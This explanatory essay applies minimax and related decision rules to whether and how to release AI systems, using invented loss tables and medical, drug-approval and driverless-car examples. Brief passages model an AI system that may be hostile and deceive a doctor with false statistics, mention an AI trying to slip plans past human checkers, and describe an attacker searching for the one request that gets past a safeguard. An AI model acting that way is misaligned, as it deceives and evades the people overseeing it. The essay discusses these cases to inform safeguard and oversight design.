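# When Minimax Planning Is Too Conservative for Deploying AI Systems

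## Setting up the deployment decision

Minimax is a rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. A person who follows it takes the option whose worst possible result is least bad. When outcomes are measured as gains rather than losses, the same rule is called maximin. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in a 1950 book. Leonard Savage, who reviewed the book a year later, thought it too pessimistic to consider only worst cases and proposed a rival rule, as the economists Dominitz and Manski recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Developers of AI systems now face a version of the same dispute when they decide whether to release a system and how closely to watch it afterwards, usually without knowing how likely serious harm is.

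Current practice is somewhat cautious. Before a high-stakes release, internal reviewers, compliance staff and outside experts each apply their own requirements. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) reports that one critical failure often blocks deployment, however well the system does elsewhere. For the most capable models, many of the rules are in a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it will assess severe risks and decide on safeguards and release. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and a California law now requires large developers to publish one every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

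### Options, states and losses

Whether all this caution is excessive depends on what the chooser stands to lose either way, and a table is the simplest way to show that. Each row is an option the chooser can take. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that affects the outcome and that the chooser neither knows nor controls. Each cell holds a loss, a number for how bad that option turns out in that state. The table below uses invented numbers.

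| | Sound | Flawed | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Staged release | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Full release | 0 | 20 | 200 |

Holding means not releasing the system. A staged release gives restricted access under close monitoring, and a full release gives everyone access. In the sound state, the system behaves in use much as it did in testing. In the flawed state, it has faults that do moderate damage once many people rely on it. In the dangerous state, it can cause severe harm that its safeguards do not contain.

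A loss here counts benefit forgone as well as harm done. The zero point is the outcome in which everyone gets the benefits of a sound system and nobody suffers, and holding falls short of that by 10 whatever the system is really like. If the chooser left out the forgone benefits, holding would score 0 in every column and no other option could beat it. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, use a medical case with the same structure. A surgeon can remove a tumour that may or may not be malignant. Surgery eliminates any cancer, and its side effects are equally bad for the patient either way. Watching and waiting is better than surgery if the tumour is benign and worse if it is malignant. Holding a system back is like surgery because it is a precaution that carries the same loss in every case.

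Minimax uses only the order of the losses, not their sizes. If the 200 were 2,000, the worst case of full release would still be the worst of the three. Averaging losses across states also requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another. If the numbers record only an order, relabeling the scale can reverse which option has the lower average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of such a reversal. Someone who can say that a disaster would be worse than a delay, but not whether it would be ten or a thousand times as bad, can therefore use minimax but can't meaningfully average the losses.

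States should also not depend on the option chosen. The encyclopedia's example is a smoker wondering whether to quit. If the states are how long the smoker lives, the choice changes how likely each state is, because smoking shortens life. The states should instead describe how the smoker's body is disposed to react to smoke. Similarly, "a catastrophe happens" is a poor state for a release decision, since releasing the system makes a catastrophe more likely. "The system has abilities that the safeguards cannot contain" is a better one because it is true or false before anyone decides.

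The loss for staged release in the dangerous state is only 18 because the developer is expected to notice the trouble and withdraw the system. That withdrawal is a second decision, which the table doesn't show. Decision theorists use the story of Ulysses to illustrate this problem. He had himself tied to the mast because he predicted that, once he heard the sirens, he would no longer want to sail home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "sophisticated chooser" for someone who plans around what they will in fact do later. If paying customers and a rival's launch would make withdrawal unlikely, the loss should be somewhere between 18 and 200.

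Once the table is complete, the chooser can eliminate dominated options. An option is dominated if some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose monitoring costs almost nothing, and a developer considers a fourth plan, restricted access without monitoring. If its losses are 3, 9 and 60 (also invented), staged release matches it in the first column and beats it in the other two, so the developer can drop the fourth plan. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers on this step, but it seldom leaves only one option. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting." In the table above, full release is best if the system is sound, staged release if it is flawed, and holding if it is dangerous, so all three remain.

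### Whose losses count

The losses in a deployment decision can fall on different people. The developer may lose revenue or reputation. Users may lose money or go without a useful tool. People who never used the system can be harmed by what others do with it, and some harms, such as damage to public trust or shared infrastructure, fall on society at large. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory does not specify which of these losses to include, so the chooser must decide that before comparing options. Economists who study public policy usually try to count everyone, often by adding up the welfare of the whole population. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) notes Paul Samuelson's view that society should supply the values and economists should trace their consequences.

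Laws define harms more narrowly for their own purposes. The California statute, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. That definition may be a sensible trigger for a reporting duty, but it would be a poor guide to all the possible losses, because it omits a fraud that ruins a few thousand households and the harm to patients who would have benefited from a system that was not deployed.

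No choice of criterion can correct a loss table that leaves out people who would be affected. Suppose the only loss from holding is the developer's own lost revenue, and the developer would bear only a fortieth of the harm from a full release. On the developer's private table, the loss from holding is still 10 in every state, while the losses from full release are 0, 0.5 and 5. Full release has the smaller loss in every state, so even minimax, the most cautious of the criteria, ranks it higher. The rule was conservative enough, but the table omitted most of the people at risk. An observer who saw only the decision might miss this, call the developer reckless and recommend a more conservative rule.

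### Which states to list

The list of states can settle a decision before any criterion is applied. Without the dangerous column in the running table, staged release dominates holding, with losses of 3 and 6 against 10 and 10. Without the flawed column as well, full release dominates every other option. Dominitz and Manski associate too short a list with this error of wrongly discarding options as dominated. They call the state of mind behind it "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible foundation. Manski distinguishes several types of incredible certitude. The one he calls wishful extrapolation is the most tempting for a developer with good test results, who may reason that because the system behaved well for hundreds of testers, it will behave well for a hundred million users.

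A list of states can also be too long. Suppose we add a fourth state in which even a few vetted users could do damage worth 1,000. If careful testing has shown that the system cannot manage the early steps of any such attack, even with expert help, then keeping that state ignores credible information. Dominitz and Manski call this nihilism. It retains options that a better list would have eliminated, and it makes any worst-case criterion depend on the one state that the evidence had ruled out. Much of what people dislike about worst-case planning may come from lists like this.

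The paper calls the middle ground between these two errors a realistic list, and admits that the word is vague. Its more useful advice is to start with almost no assumptions, see which options survive, and then add assumptions one at a time, or to start with strong assumptions and relax them. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people will believe, and this exercise shows how each assumption changes the conclusion. For a release decision, that means starting with all three columns, asking what evidence would justify removing "dangerous", and keeping that column if the only reason to remove it is a hunch.

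In November 2026 Dominitz and Manski went further and called their own earlier guidance "too loose", because they now think a state should not have to be either on the list or off it. They propose to give each state a degree of membership in the list, between 0 and 1. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to one, so a chooser can raise one state's number without lowering the others. They also add a residual state to cover whatever nobody has thought of. The losses there are unknown by definition, but the chooser may be able to bound how much worse one option could turn out than another. If full release could go wrong in unforeseen ways and holding could not, a large enough bound, multiplied by a high enough degree of membership, can change the decision to holding. This is an attractive way to allow for the unforeseen, though somebody still has to pick the numbers. Dominitz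 and Manski concede that people may find it hard to assign one to the residual state, and they plan to study whether decision-makers find the idea useful.

A decision-maker who knows which possibilities to include must still decide how finely to divide them. Someone who has no idea of the probabilities might treat the three states as equally likely. The average loss is then 10 for holding, 9 for staged release and about 73 for full release, so staged release is the best choice. But if "dangerous" is split into two columns with identical losses, say for misuse by criminals and misuse by governments, there are four equally likely states. Staged release now averages 11.25 and holding has the lowest average loss, even though nothing about the world has changed.

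The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that the difficulty extends well beyond this equal-weights rule. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) proves that no rule for choosing without probabilities can be immune to such splitting and also meet four other conditions, each hard to give up. One of the four requires a dominated option to rank below the option that dominates it. Minimax is immune to splitting, since copying a column doesn't change any option's worst case, but it violates this dominance condition. It treats losses of 9, 9 and 10 as no better than losses of 10, 10 and 10. This is a good reason to strike out dominated options before applying minimax.

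As a remedy, Gustafsson considers treating two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Misuse by criminals and misuse by governments would then get separate columns if, for instance, vetting users would stop the first but not the second. He concedes that this test would probably increase the number of states enormously, because for almost any two states, some conceivable option has different outcomes in them. A working team will have to limit itself to distinctions that affect the outcomes of its own options, and should check whether dividing the states differently changes the answer.

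### Known and unknown probabilities

Choices differ in what the chooser knows about how likely each state, or column of the table, is. Economists since Frank Knight (1921) have called a choice with known odds, such as buying a lottery ticket, a choice under risk. Most choices don't have such clear odds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have good weather statistics for the region but must still judge whether they apply to this mountain today. When the chooser can list the states but has no agreed or well-founded probabilities for them, the choice is made under ambiguity, also called deep or Knightian uncertainty.

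Releasing a new AI system usually involves ambiguity, because tests before deployment do not always predict how the system will behave in the world. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* relays this finding from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Developers also often keep key information to themselves, so a regulator or customer may face more ambiguity than the developer about the same system.

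More testing does not necessarily help. Dominitz and Manski show why with surveys in which some people never answer. A larger survey with the same response rate only adds information about the people who answer. The same arithmetic applies to tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's tests resemble 95 per cent of what users will ask, and that one in a thousand responses to those requests is harmful. Among responses to the other 5 per cent, anywhere from none to all could be harmful. The overall rate of harmful responses therefore lies between about 0.1 and 5.1 per cent, a range as wide as the untested share. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the estimate for the tested part more precise, but the range would still be 5 percentage points wide.

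To narrow the range, the developer needs a different kind of evidence or an assumption. The convenient assumption is that untested requests are like tested ones, which yields a single figure of 0.1 per cent and is often incredible certitude again. The developer might instead make the weaker assumption that untested requests go wrong at most ten times as often as tested ones. The resulting range, 0.095 to 0.145 per cent, is narrow enough to use, and critics can see which assumption to dispute.

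The main criteria give different rules for choosing an option from a table like the one above. Under minimax, a person chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss. To minimise expected loss, they weight each loss by the probability of its state and choose the option with the lowest total. Under minimax regret, Savage's alternative, they compare each option's loss in each state with the lowest loss possible in that state, and choose the option whose largest gap is smallest. Under robust satisficing, they set a maximum acceptable loss and choose the option that stays within it even if their estimates are badly wrong.

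## Testing whether the worst case should decide

If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in state s, minimax selects the a that achieves

min over a of [ max over s of L(a, s) ].

In the running table, the largest losses are 10 for holding, 18 for staged release and 200 for full release, so a developer who follows minimax holds the system back. Minimax doesn't use probabilities, so the answer is the same whether the dangerous state has one chance in three or one in a billion.

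### A rule from the theory of games

Minimax comes from the study of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about such games in 1928. A chess player has good reason to expect the opponent's best reply, since the opponent is looking for it. Wald knew von Neumann's work and proposed minimax as a rule for statisticians in 1939, as Giocoli recounts in *From Wald to Savage* (2011). By 1945 Wald was describing a statistical problem as a game against Nature, in which the statistician chooses a procedure and Nature chooses the true state of the world.

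Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes" to maximise the statistician's losses. His defence of minimax was only that, since the statistician doesn't know Nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did wish to.

Many statisticians were unconvinced by the minimax rule. Robbins (1951), in a review of Wald's *Statistical decision functions*, expected minimax solutions to be of little interest and gave an example about estimating a proportion. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 trials to estimate how often an AI system gives a harmful answer. The ordinary estimate is the share of harmful answers in the trials. The minimax estimate minimises the worst possible average squared error by pulling the result towards one half, as if the tester had added 100 imaginary trials and half of them had produced harmful answers. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the minimax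 estimate averages about 1.5 per cent, and its average squared error is about 25 times the ordinary estimate's. The minimax estimate does better only if the true rate is between about 43 and 57 per cent, and even there the ordinary estimate's average squared error is at most 2 per cent larger, so few testers would choose the minimax estimate.

### The probabilities behind a minimax choice

A prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the states before seeing new evidence. For each prior, some option has the lowest expected loss. The least favourable prior is the one that makes this lowest loss as high as possible. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice also minimises expected loss under some prior. That prior is usually the least favourable one. So one can work backwards from a minimax decision to probabilities that would justify it.

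In *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, LaValle (2020) tests whether the worst case should decide a small gamble. A friend offers either one euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros, which might bounce. Minimax recommends the cash, even if the friend is rich and reliable. Someone who weighed the outcomes by probability would take the cash only if they thought the cheque was more than 99.9 per cent likely to bounce. LaValle asks what could justify that assumption.

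In the running table, holding has the lowest expected loss only if the expected loss of staged release is at least 10. If the system is certain to be flawed when it isn't dangerous, this requires the probability of danger to be at least one in three. If it is certain to be sound when it isn't dangerous, the probability must be at least 7 in 15, or about 47 per cent. A developer who holds on minimax grounds is therefore acting like someone who thinks the dangerous state is at least that likely. Some people do believe this of some systems and would defend it, but holding would be harder to justify for a developer whose own staff put the chance at 1 per cent.

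### Why test results may not matter

Savage called minimax too pessimistic when applied directly to losses. In his 1951 review, which Giocoli describes, he wrote of this version that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". The reputation has lasted, and *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative". Savage's most damaging objection was that in some problems no experiment, however informative, would change what a minimax chooser did.

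His example in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) is a ladder owner who is about to climb a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10, because of injuries, if it is defective. Under minimax, the owner replaces the ladder, which may be sensible. But suppose the owner can test it first for free. Unless the tests can rule out a defect altogether, the worst case of using the ladder is still an injury. Savage found it absurd that the owner would therefore replace it however well it did in the tests.

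A pre-release test can be just as useless to a developer who follows minimax. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test flags a dangerous system 80 per cent of the time and any other system 5 per cent of the time. The developer might plan to hold the system if the test flags it and release it otherwise. The table gives the average loss of each plan in each state.

| Plan | Sound | Flawed | Dangerous | Worst |
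|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hold after a flag, otherwise staged release | 3.35 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Hold after a flag, otherwise full release | 0.5 | 19.5 | 48 | 48 |

The figure of 11.6 is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 18, because the test misses one dangerous system in five. Compared with always holding, the plan with a staged release lowers the loss by 6.65 if the system is sound and by 3.8 if it is flawed, but raises it by 1.6 if the system is dangerous. Many people would accept that trade-off, and whether they should depends on how likely each state is. Minimax rules out the plan regardless of those probabilities.

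Randomizing the plan doesn't change the choice under minimax. If the developer draws lots after a clean result and stages the release with probability q, the average loss in the dangerous state is 10 + 1.6q, which is more than 10 for any q above zero. A better test doesn't change the choice either, unless it never misses a dangerous system. With a test that misses only one in a million, the loss in the dangerous state is 10.000008, so the developer must still hold. With a test that never misses, the plan that follows the test has the same worst case as always holding and does better in the other two states, so the developer can rule out always holding as dominated.

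This is not a quirk of the invented numbers. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general result. A policymaker sees some noisy data and then decides what share of a population should get a new policy, anywhere from nobody to everybody. Their theorem has two conditions:

1. In at least one state, the status quo is at least as good as the new policy.
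2. The lowest welfare the status quo can produce in any state is the same as the lowest it can produce among the states where keeping it is right.

If both conditions hold, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin choice.

The proof starts with the states in which the status quo is the right choice. No use of the data can beat keeping the status quo in those states, so no plan can guarantee more than its lowest welfare there. By the second condition, that is also the lowest welfare the status quo produces in any state. Keeping the status quo regardless of the data therefore gives the best guarantee available, however accurate the data are. The theorem assumes normally distributed data, but these steps don't depend on that, so the reasoning also covers a test with only two results. Holding meets the second condition because it loses 10 in every state, including the dangerous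 one, where it is the right choice.

The theorem allows other maximin plans. When both policies could turn out arbitrarily badly, every plan is typically maximin, which is no more helpful. Dominance may not rule out any plans either. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that no plan for using the data is dominated if, for some range of findings, even unlimited data would not be enough to tell which policy is better. A developer whose tests don't resemble real use is in much the same position.

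Votes, like tests, can fail to change a maximin planner's decision. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows how well off people are under the present policy and who would vote to replace it. The planner can tell from the votes who would gain and who would lose, but not how much. A maximin planner must allow for the possibility that the winners would gain almost nothing and the losers would lose everything, and so keeps the present policy even if 99 people in 100 want the new one.

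LaValle describes a robot whose sonar usually measures the distance to a wall well but occasionally misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the designers allow for that error at every reading, worst-case reasoning can make the sonar useless. They can use the sonar if they exclude the error, but then the robot may fall short of its "guaranteed" performance. Excluding the error is a judgement about its probability, even if the designers never assign it a number. A developer who drops a far-fetched state so that a release passes the minimax test is making the same kind of judgement.

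Savage's alternative, minimax regret, agrees with minimax only in special cases, although Manski notes that people sometimes confuse the two. Critics have since argued that minimax regret can also ignore relevant evidence. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, found it less vulnerable to this problem. In some problems, no experiment has any value to someone who applies minimax to losses, but it is always possible to devise an experiment that someone using minimax regret would value.

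### When minimax recommends full release

Minimax may favour a reckless option, despite its reputation for caution, because it picks whichever option does least badly in the worst state on the list. Suppose the developer adds a state in which a careless rival sets the pace of deployment. If the developer holds back, everybody ends up using the rival's badly secured system, whereas if it releases, a somewhat safer product takes part of the market, though the outcome is still terrible. If this is the worst state on the list, minimax favours release. The losses in the new column are invented, like the others.

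| | Sound | Flawed | Dangerous | Careless rival | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 250 | 250 |
| Staged release | 3 | 6 | 18 | 220 | 220 |
| Full release | 0 | 20 | 200 | 210 | 210 |

Minimax now selects full release because full release is 10 points better than staged release in the rival column, even though it is 182 points worse in the dangerous column. A developer who wanted to race could add this state, follow minimax, the most conservative rule in the textbook, and release the system to everyone.

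The test doesn't stop this developer from releasing the system to everyone either, even when it flags the system as dangerous. Suppose the test flags 5 per cent of systems in the rival state, as it does in the other states where the system is not dangerous. A plan to stage the release after a flag and release fully otherwise then has an average loss of 210.5 in the rival state, compared with 210 for full release. The theorem's reasoning now favours full release instead of holding, because full release has its worst loss in a state where it is the right choice, and holding no longer does.

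The rival state may well be real, and leaving it out to get a cautious answer would be no more honest than adding it to get a bold one. But the developer should worry that the answer depends so heavily on a few points in one column. Those figures are guesses about how a competitor and its customers will behave, and few developers could say with confidence whether full release is 10 points better there than staged release or 10 points worse.

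### Relying on an AI system that may be hostile

A decision-maker can also give the worst case some weight without letting it decide everything. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies this compromise for a user who must decide how much to rely on an AI system that may be aligned, meaning it pursues the user's aims, or may be working against them.

Their example is a risky medical treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and -1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor knows what share of patients would benefit but not which ones, while the AI system can use further data to tell which ones would. The doctor decides how many patients to treat and lets the system choose which ones. In the best case it picks the patients who would benefit, and in the worst case it picks those who would not.

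Suppose four patients in nine would benefit. Without the system, the doctor's best choice is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. If the system sees all the data and chooses four ninths of the patients, the average payoff is 4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. Treating fewer patients shrinks both figures equally. Fudenberg and Liang plot the best combinations of best-case and worst-case payoffs as a frontier. They prove that when the doctor places no limit on the system's information, the frontier is a straight line along which every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst. The doctor should then rely on the system fully if they give the worst case less than half the weight, and not at all if they give it more than half.

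The doctor can increase the possible gain relative to the possible loss by limiting what the system knows. Suppose the data are coarse enough that the treatment works for at least a third of the patients in any category the system can distinguish, and the doctor lets it choose one patient in six. If the system is aligned, everyone it chooses benefits, and the payoff is 1/6. If it is hostile, at least a third of those it chooses still benefit, and the payoff is at worst −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. A doctor who puts five eighths of the weight on the worst case scores −1/9 by giving the system all the data, 0 by not using the system, and 1/36 by restricting it in this way.

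Fudenberg and Liang find that where treatment usually fails, the best restriction lets the system identify patients who will clearly benefit but limits how well it can identify those who will clearly be harmed. A doctor who grows more cautious should stop relying on the system first in the groups where the right default is most obvious. In their example, the first group is patients over 75, of whom one in ten would benefit, followed by the middle-aged, at seven in ten, and then the youngest, at four in nine. A doctor who cares only about the worst case gains nothing from the system in any group.

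In the first version of Fudenberg and Liang (2025), a hostile system can be hard to detect. The system reports statistics, and the doctor acts on them. Suppose 40 per cent of patients would benefit from treatment, and some attribute divides the patients into groups of 60 and 40 per cent. The system reports that two thirds of the larger group would benefit and none of the smaller. This agrees with the known average, so the doctor can't tell that the report is false. The doctor treats the whole larger group, and in the worst case nobody in it benefits, for a payoff of −0.6. The revised model fixes the share of patients treated at 40 per cent, which raises the worst-case payoff to −0.4.

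The model is deliberately simplified. It assumes that the system is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and that the doctor decides once and never learns from the results. It still suggests that, in a staged release, admitting fewer users may only reduce the benefits and harms together, while restricting what a hostile user or system could do with its access can reduce the harms more than the benefits.

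### The case for planning for the worst

Wald's game against Nature is a good description when there is a real opponent. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards block 999 of the 1,000 ways of asking for help with a crime. Ordinary users will seldom come across the one that still works, but a determined attacker can try all 1,000 and will then tell other people which one works. The developer can't treat one in a thousand as the probability of failure, because the attacker chooses the request after seeing the safeguards. Similarly, if ten people are checking the plans of an AI system that is trying to get something past them, the most harmful plan they would fail to notice matters far more than the share of possible plans that are harmful.

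Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have other reasons for worst-case thinking too. These are easy to confuse with the argument from an opponent, and most of them support something other than minimax:

- Training might be more likely to produce a misaligned system than an aligned one. But the training process isn't searching for the worst system it could produce. If half the systems it might produce are fine, the developer has an even chance of getting a good one. This is an argument about probabilities.
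- Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message. They don't believe this, but a method that works under that assumption also works under easier ones. The same reasoning is a good guide to designing safeguards. It doesn't settle whether to release a system whose safeguards fall short, and sometimes no design can meet the standard.
- A researcher may get the most from an hour's work by preparing for a future in which success and failure are about equally likely. Someone who is optimistic overall should then study futures that are worse than expected, and a pessimist should study better ones. This concerns where to spend effort.
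- Many unlikely faults can add up. If a system has 100 independent ways to fail and each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. The remedy is to count them all.
- People tend to be too optimistic about their own plans. They can correct for this by raising their estimates of what could go wrong.

Irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution. A developer who holds a system back for three months can still release it afterwards, but can't take back the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once they are published. A good average over many releases is also little comfort if one of them could do irreparable damage. Still, a chooser who can say how bad the damage would be can enter it in the table as a very large loss and weight it by its probability. Irreversibility favours minimax most strongly when the chooser can say only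 that nothing else in the table would make up for the harm. It can also count against holding a system back, since the death of a patient waiting for a treatment is irreversible too.

The last condition is that the safe option should sacrifice little. Savage, writing about the version of the rule that uses regrets, found it acceptable when the most the chosen option can lose is small compared with what other serious options could lose in states that common sense does not dismiss. If an adviser claims to know that another option is better, the chooser can reply that the minimax option can lose only a little and that the adviser can't promise the same. In the running table, where holding can lose 10, this is a strong reply to someone recommending full release, which can lose 200, but a weak reply to someone recommending staged release, which can lose 18. If holding lost only 1 instead of 10,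 it would beat staged release in every state, and a developer could give up at most 1 by holding.

Savage also saw a use for minimax regret in groups whose members disagree about the probabilities, because it limits how bad the decision can look to any one member. A company's release board is often such a group. But by 1961, Giocoli reports, Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

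### Questions to ask before using minimax

A decision-maker can check whether these conditions hold by asking the following questions about a particular release.

1. Will anyone choose the state after seeing the decision? An attacker probing safeguards does. Whether a model already has some dangerous ability is a fact that nobody adjusts in response to the release plan, though someone may later exploit it. One release can involve both kinds of uncertainty, and the developer can plan for the worst attack without assuming the worst about everything else.
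2. Can the developer undo the release, and will it? The answer should name the person who could withdraw the system, the evidence that would lead them to do so, and how much harm could happen first.
3. How much does the safest option give up compared with the next safest? In the running table, holding instead of staging the release costs 7 if the system is sound and 4 if it is flawed, and saves 8 if it is dangerous.
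4. What test result would change the decision? If the answer is none, the developer should either stop describing the tests as a basis for the release decision or stop using minimax.
5. Which state supplies the worst case, and would a small change to its losses reverse the choice? In the example with the careless rival, adding 11 to the loss from full release in that one state is enough to make staged release the minimax choice.
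6. How likely would the worst state have to be for someone weighing the losses by probability to make the same choice? For holding in the original table, the answer is at least one in three. A developer who would be embarrassed to defend that figure in public needs some other reason to hold.

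## Estimating what caution costs

The case for holding a system back depends on the 10 in the holding row, which is the benefit people forgo. That figure was invented, but researchers in medicine and road safety have estimated real ones. They multiply the number of people who would have used the system during the delay by how much more each would have benefited from it than from what they use now. They then subtract the harm the system would have done.

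### A year without AI in breast screening

The estimate is easiest when researchers have already compared the system with current practice in a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system helped radiologists spot cancers and determined whether each scan needed one reader or two (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

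Radiologists working with the AI system found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent in the standard group. The rest were interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

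These figures are enough to estimate what a year's delay would cost a programme that screens a million women a year. If 1.76 interval cancers are the 26.2 per cent that standard screening misses, it must find about 4.96 cancers per 1,000 women. The same sum for the AI group gives 6.40. The cost of the delay then depends on what one counts:

- The programme would find about 1,440 fewer cancers at screening.
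- If both groups really had the same number of cancers, 6.72 per 1,000, the extra 6.7 percentage points of detection would amount to about 450 cancers.
- About 210 more women would have an interval cancer.

The first figure is probably too high. The trial assigned women to groups at random, so both groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, yet screening found 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.72 without. Some of that gap may be due to chance. Some may be cancers that standard screening would have caught in a later round, or slow-growing ones that would never have made the woman ill and that lead to needless treatment when found. The figure of 210 avoids this problem, but the difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, so the true number could be zero. A few hundred later diagnoses per million women is a defensible estimate.

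The estimate assumes that the programme could switch to AI all at once and that the women it screens, its scanners and its radiologists resemble Sweden's. Delaying the switch would not spare anyone a false alarm, since 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. To estimate the years of life lost to later diagnoses, the programme would also need to know how much a diagnosis delayed by up to two years harms a patient.

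### How much proof to ask of a new drug

Most systems come up for release before anyone has evidence this good, and the chooser must decide how much to demand. Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can wrongly approve a drug that has side effects and does not work, or wrongly reject one that works. For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard makes wrong approvals rarer and wrong rejections more common. The conventional standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a useless drug, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead look for the standard that minimises the expected loss to patients.

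Montazerhodjat and Lo's working paper of the same title (2015) sets out the method. They score harm on a scale where death is 1. A wrong approval scores 0.07 per patient, an estimate of the average harm from medical side effects. A wrong rejection scores the severity of the disease per patient, which they calculate from American data on deaths and disability in 2010. They multiply both scores by the number of patients. They also count harm during the trial, because participants may take a harmful drug and each extra participant delays a good drug for everyone. They assume even odds that the drug works and search for the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

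| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Approve if the chance that it works exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 28% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The last column depends only on the costs. If the severity is s, approval has the lower expected cost when the chance that the drug works is above 0.07 / (0.07 + s). The same formula gives the 7 in 15 threshold in the running table, above which holding has a lower expected cost than a staged release. There, 7 is the cost of holding back a sound system and 8 is the cost of staging a dangerous one.

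The best standard is looser than 2.5 per cent for 20 of the 25 diseases in the working paper and stricter for the other five. The 2019 version gives ranges instead of single figures, with 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate that a trial with the 2.5 per cent standard and a 90 per cent chance of approving a drug that works would be the best design for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. All 25 diseases are more severe than that, and all except a viral pneumonia are more common.

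The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The calculation counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss from a wrong rejection, although the trials in the model look for a fairly small improvement, an eighth of a standard deviation. If a drug for pancreatic cancer removed only a tenth of the burden, the loss from rejecting it would be 0.071 per patient, and the regulator should require a roughly even chance that it works, instead of a 9 per cent chance. The calculation also assumes even starting odds. If only one candidate drug in ten worked, the trial evidence would have to be nine times as favourable to justify approval. A looser standard might itself lower the starting odds by encouraging companies to submit weaker drugs. But under any of these assumptions, the worse the disease, the less proof the regulator should require. An AI developer ignores this pattern if it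 sets the same pass mark for a product that helps doctors spot sepsis and one that writes birthday cards.

### Driverless cars, forecast and measured

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a forecast by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation. In one scenario, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The cars improve as they drive, until they are about 90 per cent safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 per cent of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on near-perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

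In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, releasing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long run. The result depends on the assumption that the cars improve mainly by driving on public roads, so a ban on imperfect cars also slows their improvement. Kalra, whose husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time, thought the right moment for release was somewhere between "just better" than people and "nearly perfect". She did not recommend releasing the cars any earlier because she thought a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry.

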